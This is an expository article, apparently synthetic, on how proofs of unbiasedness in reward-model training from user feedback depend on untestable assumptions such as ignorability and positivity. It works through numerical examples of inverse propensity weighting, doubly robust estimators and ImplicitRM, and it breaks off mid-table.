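# How much provable unbiasedness in preference learning depends on untestable causal assumptions

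## What do "unbiased" and "untestable" mean here?

Preference learning means estimating what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour. Search engines, recommender systems and chat assistants all depend on it. The data are nearly always lopsided, because a few people respond and most do not, and those few may differ from the rest in the preferences being estimated. Statisticians and computer scientists have devised many corrections for this, and a good number come with a mathematical proof that the result is unbiased. Each proof starts from assumptions about how users behave. Developers can test some of these assumptions against their data, but they cannot test others by collecting more of the same data.

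### Reward models and their training data

In chat assistants, preference learning usually produces a *reward model*, which scores an AI system's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. In the simplest version, each training record holds a prompt, a response, and a yes or no for whether the response satisfied the user. The reward model estimates the probability that the response satisfied the user, and training adjusts the model to lower a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the response did satisfy the user, the penalty is about 0.11 for an estimate of 0.9 and about 2.3 for an estimate of 0.1, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. When the records compare two responses, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between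 their scores. This form is convenient, but real choices need not follow it.

The finished reward model then rates responses in place of people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the language model receives a prompt and writes responses, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Nobody consults a user during this loop. A reward model that overrates long answers will therefore tend to produce an assistant that writes long answers.

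Developers train on two kinds of feedback. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement that a user deliberately gives, such as a star rating, a thumbs up or a choice between two answers. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that the system logs without asking for a judgement, such as a click, a copied paragraph, a skipped answer or a follow-up message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, then has to write back that they wanted only a YES or NO. The follow-up is clearly a complaint, though the user gave no rating.

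The boundary between implicit and explicit feedback is not always sharp. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a response. They class the heart as an implicit signal, although a user who long-presses a message to leave one is surely expressing a judgement.

Logged behaviour is attractive mostly because it is easy to collect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that ratings and comparisons interrupt users, whereas clicks and copies accumulate on their own. At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, engineers distil billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interactions into reward signals. They can ship a new version of their Composer model about every five hours, a schedule no paid panel of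 raters could match.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make a case for the practice that depends heavily on a condition: "If our reward truly captures what users want". People who click, copy or rate are not a random sample of users, and their actions don't always reflect what they think. A proof of unbiasedness appears to settle the matter. Researchers argue that training on such a log is safe because the method removes the log's skew.

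### Target, identification, estimation

Let X be a prompt together with its response. The *true preference*, Y*, is 1 if the response satisfied the user and 0 if it did not. The *feedback action*, T, is 1 if the user did anything that could reveal the preference, such as rating or copying, and 0 otherwise. The probability that T = 1 for a given response is its *propensity*. The log contains X for every response, but it contains Y* at best where T = 1, and then only if the user's action accurately reflects the preference. A developer who collects thumbs ratings can see which users gave no feedback, but this is unclear with copying, because a user who didn't copy an answer may have been dissatisfied, or satisfied with no use for a copy.

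Calling an estimate unbiased is meaningful only if its target is specified. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative research, asks researchers to state their target quantity "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". If a developer calls an estimate of user satisfaction unbiased, "satisfaction" alone is not precise enough, because it could refer to this user or to users in general, and to the moment of reading or to the following week.

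Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found this difficulty in real conversations. A user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The complaint is fair, but it is a poor guide to what other people who ask for pasta want. The researchers had a language model judge whether each piece of critical feedback should apply to all future users asking the same question, and only 47.9% of cases met that test. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the verdicts and marked 86.1% as correct. A log can therefore record what individual users wanted accurately and still be a poor record of what users want in general.

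Meta's heart emoji is a starker example. Han and colleagues labelled a response 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. Those labels are complete and correct if the target is whether a response will receive a heart, but most of the zeros are guesswork if the target is whether it satisfied the user, since only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues call the heart a proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction.

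A target is *identified* if the distribution of the observable data, together with the assumptions, determines it uniquely. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of how economists use the term, frames identification as a thought experiment: if we knew the entire population from which the data come, would we know the target? Knowing the population is like having a log that never ends, so chance plays no part.

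The assumptions are part of the definition. Lewbel writes that identification "always requires a model", where a model is everything one assumes about how people behave and how the data reach the analyst. Even researchers who run randomised experiments routinely assume, for instance, that participants do not drop out selectively and that one person's treatment does not affect the others.

Real logs are finite, which raises the problem of estimation, or how well a calculation on a finite sample recovers the target. If about half of 100 raters are satisfied, the standard error of that share is about five percentage points. With 10,000 raters it is half a point. More ratings shrink this error but don't help with identification. If people who rate differ from people who don't, ten million ratings still measure only the satisfaction of people who rate, though very precisely. Lewbel places identification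 before estimation because, when a target is not identified, no estimator can converge on the truth as the data grow.

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the samples that might have arisen equals the target, though any single estimate may still be far off. Whether an estimator is unbiased therefore depends on both the target and the model of how samples arise, which defines the average. For example, if users rate honestly, the share of thumbs up among rated responses is an unbiased estimate of the share of satisfied users among those who rate. The same calculation gives an unbiased estimate for all users only if we also assume that raters are, on average, as satisfied as everyone else.

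Published theorems have the same form. Wang and colleagues define an ideal loss as the logarithmic penalty described above, averaged over every response, with the true preference known for each. They prove that a loss one can compute is unbiased for the ideal one if their estimated probabilities of who was satisfied, and who was inclined to act, equal the true probabilities. The theorem is correct, but no proof can show that the estimated probabilities equal the true ones, because that is a fact about users.

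### What the proofs assume about users

Most corrections rely on *ignorability*, the assumption that, given the recorded features, whether a user gives feedback is independent of the true preference. In symbols, P(T = 1 | X, Y*) = P(T = 1 | X). For a chat assistant, this would mean that among people who received similar answers to similar coding questions, pleased and displeased users rate the answers equally often. Users could rate coding answers ten times as often as poetry answers without violating the assumption, provided the log records the topic.

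Economists call this idea unconfoundedness. When only preferences are missing, it is the same as what the statistician Donald Rubin called "missing at random". *Principled missing data methods for researchers* illustrates Rubin's term with a calculus course in which students with low scores on the first test are more likely to drop out and miss the last one. Scores on the last test are still missing at random as long as, among students with the same first score, dropping out is unrelated to how they would have done on it.

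Chat logs give some reason to doubt ignorability. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a public chatbot whose users gave a thumbs up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs down to 2.2%, so a little over half of the ratings were positive. Crowdworkers who read a sample of the messages that had received no feedback judged 82.5% of them good. Unhappy users may be more likely to rate messages. But crowdworkers may judge messages differently from users, and rated and unrated messages may also differ in subject, so the gap falls well short of refuting ignorability.

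Ignorability often fails because of a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that affects both which data are logged and what those data show. For example, if users facing a deadline are harder to please and less likely to leave ratings, and the log does not record the deadline, the average rating will be too high. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a case in which the confounder also affects what people judge. Medical experts ask niche questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. If the log omits their profession, a reward model trained on it may learn to reward jargon for all users.

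*Positivity* is the assumption that every relevant case has a chance above zero of receiving feedback. Suppose the assistant has a voice mode with no thumb buttons. Spoken answers then have a propensity of zero, and we can use ratings of typed answers to infer how people would rate spoken ones only if we make a further assumption about how the two are alike. Positivity is hard to satisfy literally for text, because most possible combinations of prompt and response never occur in any log. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore restate it for underlying features such as tone and topic. Even then, some combinations of features are rare. Questions about work tend to get formal answers, so the data contain few informal ones that could show whether people would have liked them.

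Two accounts of user behaviour are *observationally equivalent* if they predict exactly the same observable data. For example, an assistant whose silent users are mostly content and one whose silent users have mostly given up on it can produce the same log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lewbel uses this notion to define identification: a target is identified when no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. If two observationally equivalent accounts imply different values of the target, the analyst cannot use the log to rule either out and has to exclude one by assumption.

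An *untestable assumption* is one that no amount of the same kind of data could refute. Ignorability is the standard example. To test it for a chat assistant, a developer would have to compare how satisfied raters and non-raters were with similar answers, but the log doesn't record the satisfaction of users who left no rating.

Medical statisticians have long worked with untestable assumptions about missing data. In *What impact do assumptions about missing data have on conclusions?*, which uses colorectal cancer records, Smuk, Carpenter and Morris (2017) advise checking whether "missing at random" is plausible, but say that it is untestable. *Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials* describes a trial measuring patients' back muscle strength, in which weaker patients may be less likely to have a measurement. It is impossible to tell from the recorded strengths whether that happened.

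Being untestable doesn't make an assumption false or even doubtful. It also means only that "the same kind of data" can't test the assumption. Telephone interviews with a few hundred silent users would be a different kind of data, and they might quickly refute ignorability.

### A thousand responses

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 responses. Users rate 100 of them, with 40 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, and leave the other 900 unrated. For simplicity, assume every rating is honest, so a thumbs up means Y* = 1 and a thumbs down means Y* = 0. For the 900 unrated responses, T = 0 and Y* is unknown.

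A rating rate of 10% is high compared with rates in practice. In a nine-week study of a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

We want to know what share of all 1,000 responses satisfied the user. The naive estimate is 40%, because 40 of the 100 ratings were thumbs up.

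## How do the proofs of unbiasedness work?

The naive estimate of 40% counts every rating equally. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS), the most common correction, weights each rated response by one over its propensity. Ratings therefore count for more in situations where few people rate, because each one represents more people who didn't.

Suppose the log records the topic of each conversation, and 500 of the 1,000 responses are about coding and 500 about poetry. Users rated 80 coding answers, giving 24 a thumbs up, and 20 poetry answers, giving 16 a thumbs up. The totals are the same as before, 100 ratings and 40 thumbs up. Coding answers have a propensity of 80/500, or 0.16, so each coding rating counts as 6.25 responses. Poetry answers have a propensity of 20/500, or 0.04, so each poetry rating counts as 25. The thumbs up now represent 150 satisfying coding answers and 400 satisfying poetry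 answers out of 1,000, so the estimate rises from 40% to 55%.

The naive estimate was too low because most ratings came from coding answers, which satisfied a smaller share of readers. The new estimate is right if, for coding and poetry separately, people who rated the answers were as satisfied on average as people who read them and left no rating.

### The step that needs ignorability

Let L be the quantity we want to average over all responses. If we want the share of satisfied users, L is Y*. If we are training a reward model, L is the penalty on the model's estimate and depends only on X and Y*. Write p(X) for the propensity P(T = 1 | X), and assume for now that the developer knows it exactly. The IPS estimate is the average of T × L / p(X) over all responses, where unrated responses contribute zero because they have T = 0. Its expected value works out as follows.

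1. E[T × L / p(X)] = E[ E[T × L | X] / p(X) ]. Averaging within each group of responses that share the same features, and then across the groups, gives the same result as averaging everything at once.
2. = E[ E[T | X] × E[L | X] / p(X) ]. This line uses ignorability. If T and Y* are independent among responses with the same features, then so are T and L, and the mean of their product equals the product of their means.
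3. = E[ E[L | X] ]. The mean of T given X is p(X), which cancels. Positivity matters here, because nobody can divide by a propensity of zero.
4. = E[L], the target.

The independence in line 2 is a claim about users. Wang and colleagues make the same claim in the proof for ImplicitRM, their method for learning from clicks and copies. A developer who can see which responses received a rating can estimate p(X) well from a large enough log, but the independence in line 2 remains an assumption.

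### The bias that remains without it

The mean of a product always equals the product of the means plus the covariance. Without ignorability, then, E[T × L | X] equals p(X) × E[L | X] + Cov(T, L | X). Dividing by p(X) and subtracting the target gives the bias of IPS at a given X:

bias at X = Cov(T, L | X) / P(T = 1 | X)

The overall bias is the average of this quantity over X. Positive and negative biases can cancel in an overall satisfaction rate, but someone training a reward model needs the estimates to be right for each kind of response.

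The same bias also equals P(T = 0 | X) × (E[L | T = 1, X] − E[L | T = 0, X]), the share of silent users times the gap in average L between raters and non-raters. The log contains the share of silent users and the average among raters, but not the average among non-raters. When almost everyone is silent, as in most chat products, the bias is almost as large as the gap.

In the thumbs example, suppose the log has no useful features and the true satisfaction rate is 66.7%. The propensity is 0.1 for every response, so IPS multiplies each of the 40 thumbs up by 10, divides by 1,000, and returns 40%, the same as the naive answer. The mean of T × Y* is 0.04 and the product of the means is 0.1 × 0.667 = 0.0667, so the covariance is −0.0267. Dividing by the propensity of 0.1 gives a bias of −26.7 percentage points.

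These figures imply that satisfied users rated 6% of the time (40 out of about 667) and dissatisfied users 18% of the time (60 out of about 333). If a developer knew those two rates, IPS would give the right answer, because 40/0.06 is about 667, the true number of satisfied users. But the right weights depend on Y*, and the developer can't calculate them from a log that doesn't record Y* for silent users.

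The weights also have a limited effect on a reward model. At any given X, the factor 1/p(X) multiplies every penalty equally, so it does not change which estimate gives the lowest penalty there. A model flexible enough to fit every kind of response separately would learn the satisfaction rate among raters, with or without weights. Weighting matters when the model is too simple, or the data too thin, to fit well everywhere, because the weights then determine which errors count most.

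### Two models and the same blind spot

A *doubly robust estimator* adds a second model, m(X), which predicts L from the features. It starts from the prediction for every response, rated or not, and then uses the rated responses to correct it. The estimate is the average of

m(X) + T × (L − m(X)) / e(X)

where e(X) is the estimated propensity, which may differ from the true p(X). Taking the expected value at a given X and subtracting E[L | X] gives

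bias at X = (p(X)/e(X) − 1) × (E[L | X] − m(X)) + Cov(T, L | X) / e(X)

Under ignorability the covariance is zero, which leaves the product of two errors, one in the propensities and one in the predictions. If either error is zero, the bias disappears. The developer therefore needs only one of the two models to be right, which is an advantage when both are hard to fit.

Suppose there is a hidden confounder, such as the unrecorded deadline that makes users both harder to please and less likely to rate, and that both models fit the observed data perfectly. The estimated propensity e(X) then equals p(X), and m(X) equals the average of L among rated responses, since L is observed only for those responses. The product is zero, but the bias of IPS, Cov(T, L | X) / P(T = 1 | X), remains.

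In the thumbs example, a perfectly fitted m(X) is 0.4. The corrections from the 40 thumbs up (+0.6 each) and the 60 thumbs down (−0.4 each) add up to zero, so the estimate stays at 40%. Suppose instead that the developer knows the true satisfaction rate, 0.667, and uses it as m(X). The corrections now add up to −26.7. After weighting by 10 and dividing by 1,000, they lower the estimate by 26.7 percentage points, from 66.7% back to 40%. The correction term counts any disagreement between the raters and the prediction as an error in the prediction, even when the prediction is right.

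The usual statement of double robustness can hide this problem. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard condition that either the propensities or the imputed losses are accurate, where accurate imputation means that each imputed loss equals the actual loss for that user and item. Imputations that good would remove the bias even with a hidden confounder, because no residual would be left to weight. But to produce them, the developer would have to know what each user who gave no feedback thought.

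### From film ratings to chat logs

Statisticians used propensity weights in survey sampling and medical studies well before anyone applied them to preferences. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought them to recommender systems, treating showing a user a film like giving a patient a drug.

Their proof differs from the one above. It holds all the ratings fixed, treats only which ones users reveal as random, and divides by the propensity, which is the true probability that this user reveals a rating of this item. That probability may depend on recorded features, hidden features, and the rating itself. The proof doesn't need ignorability because the correct propensity already includes any dependence on the rating, but finding that propensity is difficult.

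Schnabel and colleagues first tested the method on film ratings using propensities they had chosen themselves. A three-star film was a quarter as likely to have a visible rating as a four-star film, and a one-star film was 1/64 as likely. They compared two predictors, one that wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films and another that did so to some four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026. The naive estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which rank the worse predictor first, whereas IPS recovered both true values almost exactly. Whether a rating was missing depended on its value, but IPS still succeeded because the researchers supplied weights that took those values into account.

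Real users' propensities are unknown, and Schnabel and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate them. The first lets the propensity depend on the rating, but needs a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen items. On a Yahoo dataset of song ratings that included such a sample, weighting by the estimated propensities cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. The second is a logistic regression on recorded features. It needs no random sample but, unlike the first method, relies on ignorability, the assumption that hidden features and the rating itself make no further difference to the propensity. On ratings of coats by 290 paid participants, weighting by the regression's estimates cut the error from 1.202 to 1.093. The datasets differ in too many respects for these results to give a clean comparison of the two methods.

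Their lemma on inaccurate propensities also applies to the thumbs example. If a developer uses a propensity of 0.1 for everyone when the true rates are 6% and 18%, the lemma gives the same error of 26.7 points as the covariance formula. One can therefore describe a failure of ignorability as an error in the propensities, but a better regression on X would not fix that error.

Feedback in chat logs may also be wrong, because users misclick or copy a bad answer to complain about it elsewhere. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a method for training reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes that addresses both label errors and selective feedback. The method corrects the loss using an explicit model of how errors arise and reweights the training examples by propensity. The paper proves that the corrected loss is equivalent to the ordinary loss on error-free labels. It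 also reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of how safely a language model handles harmful requests.

Li and colleagues, who share three names with the CausalRM team, had earlier combined the same two ingredients for recommender systems. Their derivation shows how such a noise correction can work, though CausalRM's may differ in detail. Suppose 20% of satisfied users leave a negative label by mistake and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a positive one. The method uses two new penalties, one for each observed label, chosen so that their average over these mistakes equals the ordinary penalty for the true preference. This gives two equations with two unknowns. For a model that estimates a 0.9 chance of satisfaction, the ordinary penalties are about 0.11 for a positive label and 2.30 for a negative one. The corrected penalties are −0.52 and 2.62. A satisfied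 user leaves a positive label 80% of the time and a negative one 20% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.52) + 0.2 × 2.62, or about 0.11, which matches the ordinary penalty for a positive label.

This calculation requires the two error rates. Li and colleagues obtain them by assuming that the satisfaction probability comes arbitrarily close to 1 for some user–item pairs and to 0 for others. Under this assumption, if the highest chance of a positive label for any pair is 80%, the remaining 20% must be due to labeling errors. But the same log could also come from error-free labels if the highest satisfaction probability were 80%.

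The assumption fails in their own simulation, because the true satisfaction probabilities there run only from 0.1 to 0.9. Even with unlimited data, the formula would give error rates of 27% and 17%, when the true rates are 20% and 10%. In one of the six settings they tested, the ordinary doubly robust estimate of the loss was off by 10.6%. The correction reduced that error to 5.6% with the estimated rates and to 0.9% with the true ones.

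### Feedback from people with strong feelings

CausalRM's abstract describes the selection problem as users preferring to give feedback on "responses they feel strongly about". Whether propensity weights can correct for this depends on what the propensities are based on. If strong feelings come from the topic, so that people care more about medical answers than about trivia, X captures them and weights computed from X can work. If people differ in how strongly they feel about responses with the same X, whether the weights work depends on who has the strong feelings.

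Suppose a group of responses has identical features, and half of them satisfied the user. Users with strong feelings, whether pleased or displeased, rate 20% of the time, and everyone else rates 2% of the time. If a quarter of pleased users and a quarter of displeased users feel strongly, both groups rate 6.5% of the time. Ignorability then holds, and IPS correctly returns 50%. If instead 40% of displeased users and only 10% of pleased users feel strongly, displeased users rate 9.2% of the time and pleased users 3.8%, and IPS returns 29%. The overall propensity is 6.5% in both cases, so weights computed from X are identical and cannot correct for the difference in rating rates.

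For a yes-or-no preference, propensities computed from X alone correct for strong feelings only if, among responses with the same features, pleased and displeased users are equally likely to feel strongly. The condition is harder to satisfy on a five-point scale, where strength of feeling is part of the preference. People who would give one or five stars presumably feel more strongly than people who would give three, so middle ratings are underrepresented even if the average is right.

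The benchmark gains don't show whether real users meet this condition. A language model can get better at refusing harmful requests while its reward model still mispredicts what users who gave no feedback thought of ordinary answers.

One alternative is to model the dependence between whether a user responds and what the user prefers. In *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*, Shuqiang Zhang, Yuchao Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier methods treat the unrecorded influences on each as independent. They let these influences be correlated, assume they follow a bivariate normal distribution, and estimate the correlation from the log along with the model's other parameters. They present the method as unbiased and as needing no randomised data.

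For continuous outcomes such as watch time, the assumed normal distribution provides some information about the correlation, because selection distorts the shape of the observed values in a predictable way. Yes-or-no ratings are less informative. At each X, the log contains only the share of users who respond and the share of those responses that are positive. If the functions that link features to responding and to preference can take any form, every correlation strictly between −1 and 1 can reproduce those shares exactly. The estimate must then depend on assumptions about the form of those functions, which replace the independence assumption.

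### A different guarantee for comparisons

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also applies double robustness to training on pairwise comparisons, where it protects against a different kind of error. In the paper's dataset, one language model, the *reference policy*, wrote two responses to each prompt, and a human expert chose between them. The method estimates the probability that people would prefer a new model's response to one from the reference policy. The missing data are judgements of responses that the reference policy seldom or never wrote.

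Their estimator has the same structure as the one above. A preference model predicts how often the new model's responses would win, and the recorded choices then correct this prediction. Each correction is the gap between the expert's choice and the predicted choice, weighted by how much more likely the new model is than the reference policy to write that response. The reference policy's probabilities thus serve as propensities. Developers often know these probabilities exactly because their own system generated the text, which makes them much more reliable than guesses about why users click. When the responses come from an unknown model or a mixture of models, the probabilities must also be estimated.

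Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate is *consistent*, meaning that it converges on the target as comparisons accumulate, if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. The error that would remain even with unlimited comparisons depends on the product of the two models' errors. The preference model need not be Bradley-Terry, so the guarantee can hold even when no single score for each response explains people's choices.

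They checked this on generated film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences so that they could calculate the true answer, 0.681. Over 500 simulations, the error became small when either model was right. When both were wrong, it stayed much larger and barely fell beyond 800 comparisons. They also used the estimator to train models that summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4o as judge, these models' summaries won between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time against those from seven variants of DPO (a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model).

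The proof still assumes that each record is an independent draw from the same distribution of prompts, that the reference policy writes the two responses independently, and that every pair receives a label. It also assumes a coverage condition, which corresponds to positivity and limits how much more likely the new model can be than the reference policy to write any given response. Without this condition, the new model might often answer in verse when the reference policy never did, and the comparisons would contain no evidence about verse.

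This set-up has no equivalent of T, because the expert always answers. Suppose a developer instead shows two responses to ordinary users, lets them skip the choice, and trains on the comparisons they complete. Even with a perfect preference model for those comparisons and a known reference policy, the estimate converges to the preferences of people who chose to answer, over the prompts on which they answered. To extend it to everyone else, the developer would again have to assume that, given the prompt and the two responses, people who skip have the same preferences as people who choose, and would also have to correct for any difference in their prompts.

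## Can silence after an answer be read as a preference?

A developer who asks users to compare two responses can at least see who skipped the choice. But a log of when users copy a response doesn't distinguish dissatisfied users from satisfied users who had no need to copy it.

Wang and colleagues built ImplicitRM for logs of this kind. For each response, the log contains Y, which is 1 if the user copied the response and 0 if not. Copying stands for any similar action, such as liking or sharing. ImplicitRM models user behaviour as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the response satisfied the user and T is 1 if the user was inclined to act. The user therefore copies a response if and only if both are 1. T has a wider meaning here than it had for ratings. It is 1 for anyone who would have copied a good answer, including someone who read a bad answer and didn't copy it.

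The two hidden variables sort responses into four groups. Only *positive-active* users, who liked the answer, copied it. *Negative-active* users would have copied a good answer but got a bad one. Passive users did nothing, whether they were satisfied (*positive-passive*) or dissatisfied (*negative-passive*).

Wang and colleagues note that people copy a useful factual answer to keep it but rarely copy a conversational reply, even one they enjoyed. Silence is therefore a stronger sign of dissatisfaction after a factual answer than after a conversational reply, and a method that treats every uncopied response as a failure will underrate good conversation.

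### How ImplicitRM fills in the missing labels

Let f be the probability that a response satisfies the user, P(Y* = 1 | X), and let g be the probability that the user is inclined to act, P(T = 1 | X). ImplicitRM estimates each with a small neural network, called a head, on top of a shared language model whose weights stay fixed. The head that estimates f is the reward model.

Wang and colleagues assume that T and Y* are independent given X, which is ignorability again. The probability of each group is then a product. For example, a user is positive-passive with probability f(1 − g).

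Training alternates between estimating the groups and updating the heads. Suppose users copied 30% of a large set of similar responses, and the current estimates are f = 0.5 and g = 0.9. Copied responses certainly belong to the positive-active group. An uncopied response is positive-passive with probability 0.5 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or about 9%. ImplicitRM therefore counts each uncopied response as 9% satisfying and trains the preference head on these fractional labels. Across all the responses, copied and uncopied, the labels average 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.09, or about 0.36, so training pulls f down towards that value. ImplicitRM trains the other head on fractional labels for T, calculated in the same way, and then re-estimates the groups using the updated heads.

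Theorem 3.2 is the guarantee of unbiasedness, which holds if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones.

The proof is short. Each fractional label estimates the probability that the user was satisfied, given X and whether the user copied the response. If these estimates are correct, their average over copied and uncopied responses is P(Y* = 1 | X), by the law of total probability. The loss is linear in the labels, so its average is the same as with the true preferences.

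### One copy rate, many satisfaction rates

With a large enough log, a developer can learn how often users copy each kind of response, which under the model is f × g. The log contains no other information about f or g separately, because Y is the only thing it records about the user's reaction. The argument that follows is not from Wang and colleagues, but it uses only their equations.

Take a copy rate of 0.3. The table gives four accounts of what happened to 1,000 such responses.

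| f | g | Copied | Satisfied, not copied | Dissatisfied, not copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 300 | 700 | 0 |

The observed data cannot distinguish between the accounts. The assistant fails 70% of its users in the top row and none in the bottom row, but a developer would see the same 300 copies in either case. More data would only make the estimate of 0.3 more precise.

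ImplicitRM's training can't choose between them either. Leaving aside a small smoothing constant in the formulas, the average label for f is

0.3 + 0.7 × f(1 − g) / (1 − fg)

Every pair in the table has fg = 0.3, so the denominator is 0.7 and cancels, leaving 0.3 + f − fg = f. The labels therefore match whatever estimate produced them, and training does not change it. The same algebra holds for g and for any other copy rate.

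A developer therefore cannot check the condition of Theorem 3.2 against the log. The condition is also more demanding than it looks, because anyone who had the true group probabilities could average the fractional labels for each kind of response and get the true f, which the reward model is supposed to learn. The theorem does show that if training starts from the truth, it stays there, apart from sampling noise. But training would also stay at any of the false accounts in the table if it started there.

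The main difficulty here is that g is unknown, not that ignorability may fail. If g is redefined as the probability that a *satisfied* user copies, which researchers who study this kind of data call the propensity, then the copy rate is f × g whether or not T and Y* are independent. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves this as a lemma. The formula for the fractional labels for f also stays the same. Assuming independence therefore doesn't help the reward model, because a copy rate of 0.3 is compatible with any f from 0.3 to 1 with or without it. A developer who knew only a range for g could infer only a range for f.

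This ambiguity matters most when it affects which answer a reward model prefers. Suppose an assistant answers some questions with a list and others of the same kind in prose, and each style satisfies 60% of readers. Only satisfied readers copy answers, and they copy lists 60% of the time and prose 10% of the time, perhaps because lists are easier to paste. The overall copy rates are then 36% for lists and 6% for prose. The same rates would result if satisfied readers copied both styles 60% of the time, but lists satisfied 60% of readers and prose only 10%. If the first explanation is true, a reward model based on the second would teach the assistant to write lists even though prose satisfies just as many readers.

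### What settles the answer in practice

Training does end somewhere, and the reward model does give each response one score. If the log doesn't determine that score, something else must.

The estimates ImplicitRM settles on depend partly on its starting values. A simplified version fits a single group of similar responses and moves each estimate all the way to its average label in every round. With a copy rate of 0.3 and starting values of f = 0.5 and g = 0.9, it settles within a few rounds at f = 0.35 and g = 0.87. Starting from f = g = 0.5, it settles at 0.55 for both, and starting from f = 0.9 and g = 0.5, it settles at f = 0.87 and g = 0.35. All three results reproduce the copy rate exactly, but the estimated satisfaction rate f ranges from 35% to 87%.

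In the full method, the heads share their weights across all responses, which limits the combinations they can produce. How much this helps depends on the form of the heads. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that if f and g are both logistic functions of the features, with different coefficients, then the copy rates determine the two functions, because the product of two logistic curves has a distinctive shape. But the copy rates do not determine which function is f and which is g, since swapping them leaves every product unchanged. The proof therefore also assumes that the coefficients of f are larger overall than those of g.

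The swap could occur in ImplicitRM. Its two heads take the same input, have the same layers, and train on losses that mirror each other. Exchanging the names "preference" and "propensity" would not change the likelihood. Unless the heads differ in their starting values or tuning, chance determines which one ends up closer to satisfaction. Neural heads are also far more flexible than logistic curves, so they lose much of the restriction on shape that made Furmańczyk and colleagues' result possible. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) assumes a logistic propensity and lists that specific form as a limitation.

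The smoothing constant also nudges the three uncopied groups towards equal size. In a model free to fit each kind of response separately, it would eventually draw f and g together, to about 0.55 each for a copy rate of 0.3. With a tiny constant this would take far longer than any realistic training run, but it shows that a term added for numerical convenience can determine an estimate about users that the data leave undetermined.

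ImplicitRM trains for up to 600 passes through the data and stops early if 30 passes bring no improvement. A developer who has only a log can measure improvement only by how well the model predicts copies, and every pair with the right product predicts them equally well. A validation set with true preferences would distinguish between these pairs, but the log doesn't contain one.

### What researchers assume instead

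Statisticians had studied this problem for years as *positive-unlabelled learning*, or PU learning, in which a classifier is trained on some labelled positive cases and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. In medical records, a standard example, a diagnosis shows that a patient has a disease, but a patient without one may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. In a chat log, the answers that users copy are the labelled positives.

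Researchers in this field discuss non-identification openly. Bekker and Davis (2018) explain in their survey, *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, that even the overall share of positives is not identifiable without further assumptions, since missing labels could mean either that positives are rare or that positives are rarely labeled. Furmańczyk and colleagues call identification "clearly impossible in general" when the propensity varies with the features in an unknown way.

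Most PU methods assume that labels are *selected completely at random*, meaning that every positive case has the same chance of being labeled. For copying, this would make g the same for all responses, but the developer would still need to know its value. A common further assumption is that some identifiable kind of response satisfies everyone, so the copy rate for that kind equals g.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) let the propensity vary with the features in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. Their practical method fits satisfaction and propensity jointly by *expectation–maximisation*, alternating between guessing hidden labels and refitting the models, much as ImplicitRM does. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that infinitely many pairs of functions maximise that method's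 objective. One pair is the trivial solution in which every positive case already has a label, shown in the top row of the table above.

Gerych and colleagues also show that the problem remains even if we assume that some kind of response satisfies everyone and that responses with higher satisfaction rates also have higher copy rates. For a copy rate s, they note, one can set f to the Nth root of s and g to s/f, so that their product is still s. With s = 0.3, N = 2 gives f = 0.55 and N = 3 gives f = 0.67, and both choices of N preserve the order.

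They then give two sets of assumptions that do identify f. Under *local certainty*, the features determine whether a case is positive, and every positive case has some chance of a label. Any kind of response that users ever copy must then satisfy everyone who reads it, and its copy rate is g. Under their *probabilistic gap* assumption, g is proportional to f and some responses satisfy everyone. If k is the highest copy rate in the log, f is the square root of s/k.

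Suppose the highest copy rate for any kind of response is 0.6, and consider again the responses that users copy 30% of the time. The estimated satisfaction rate depends on which assumption the developer adopts:

| Assumption | f | g |
|---|---|---|
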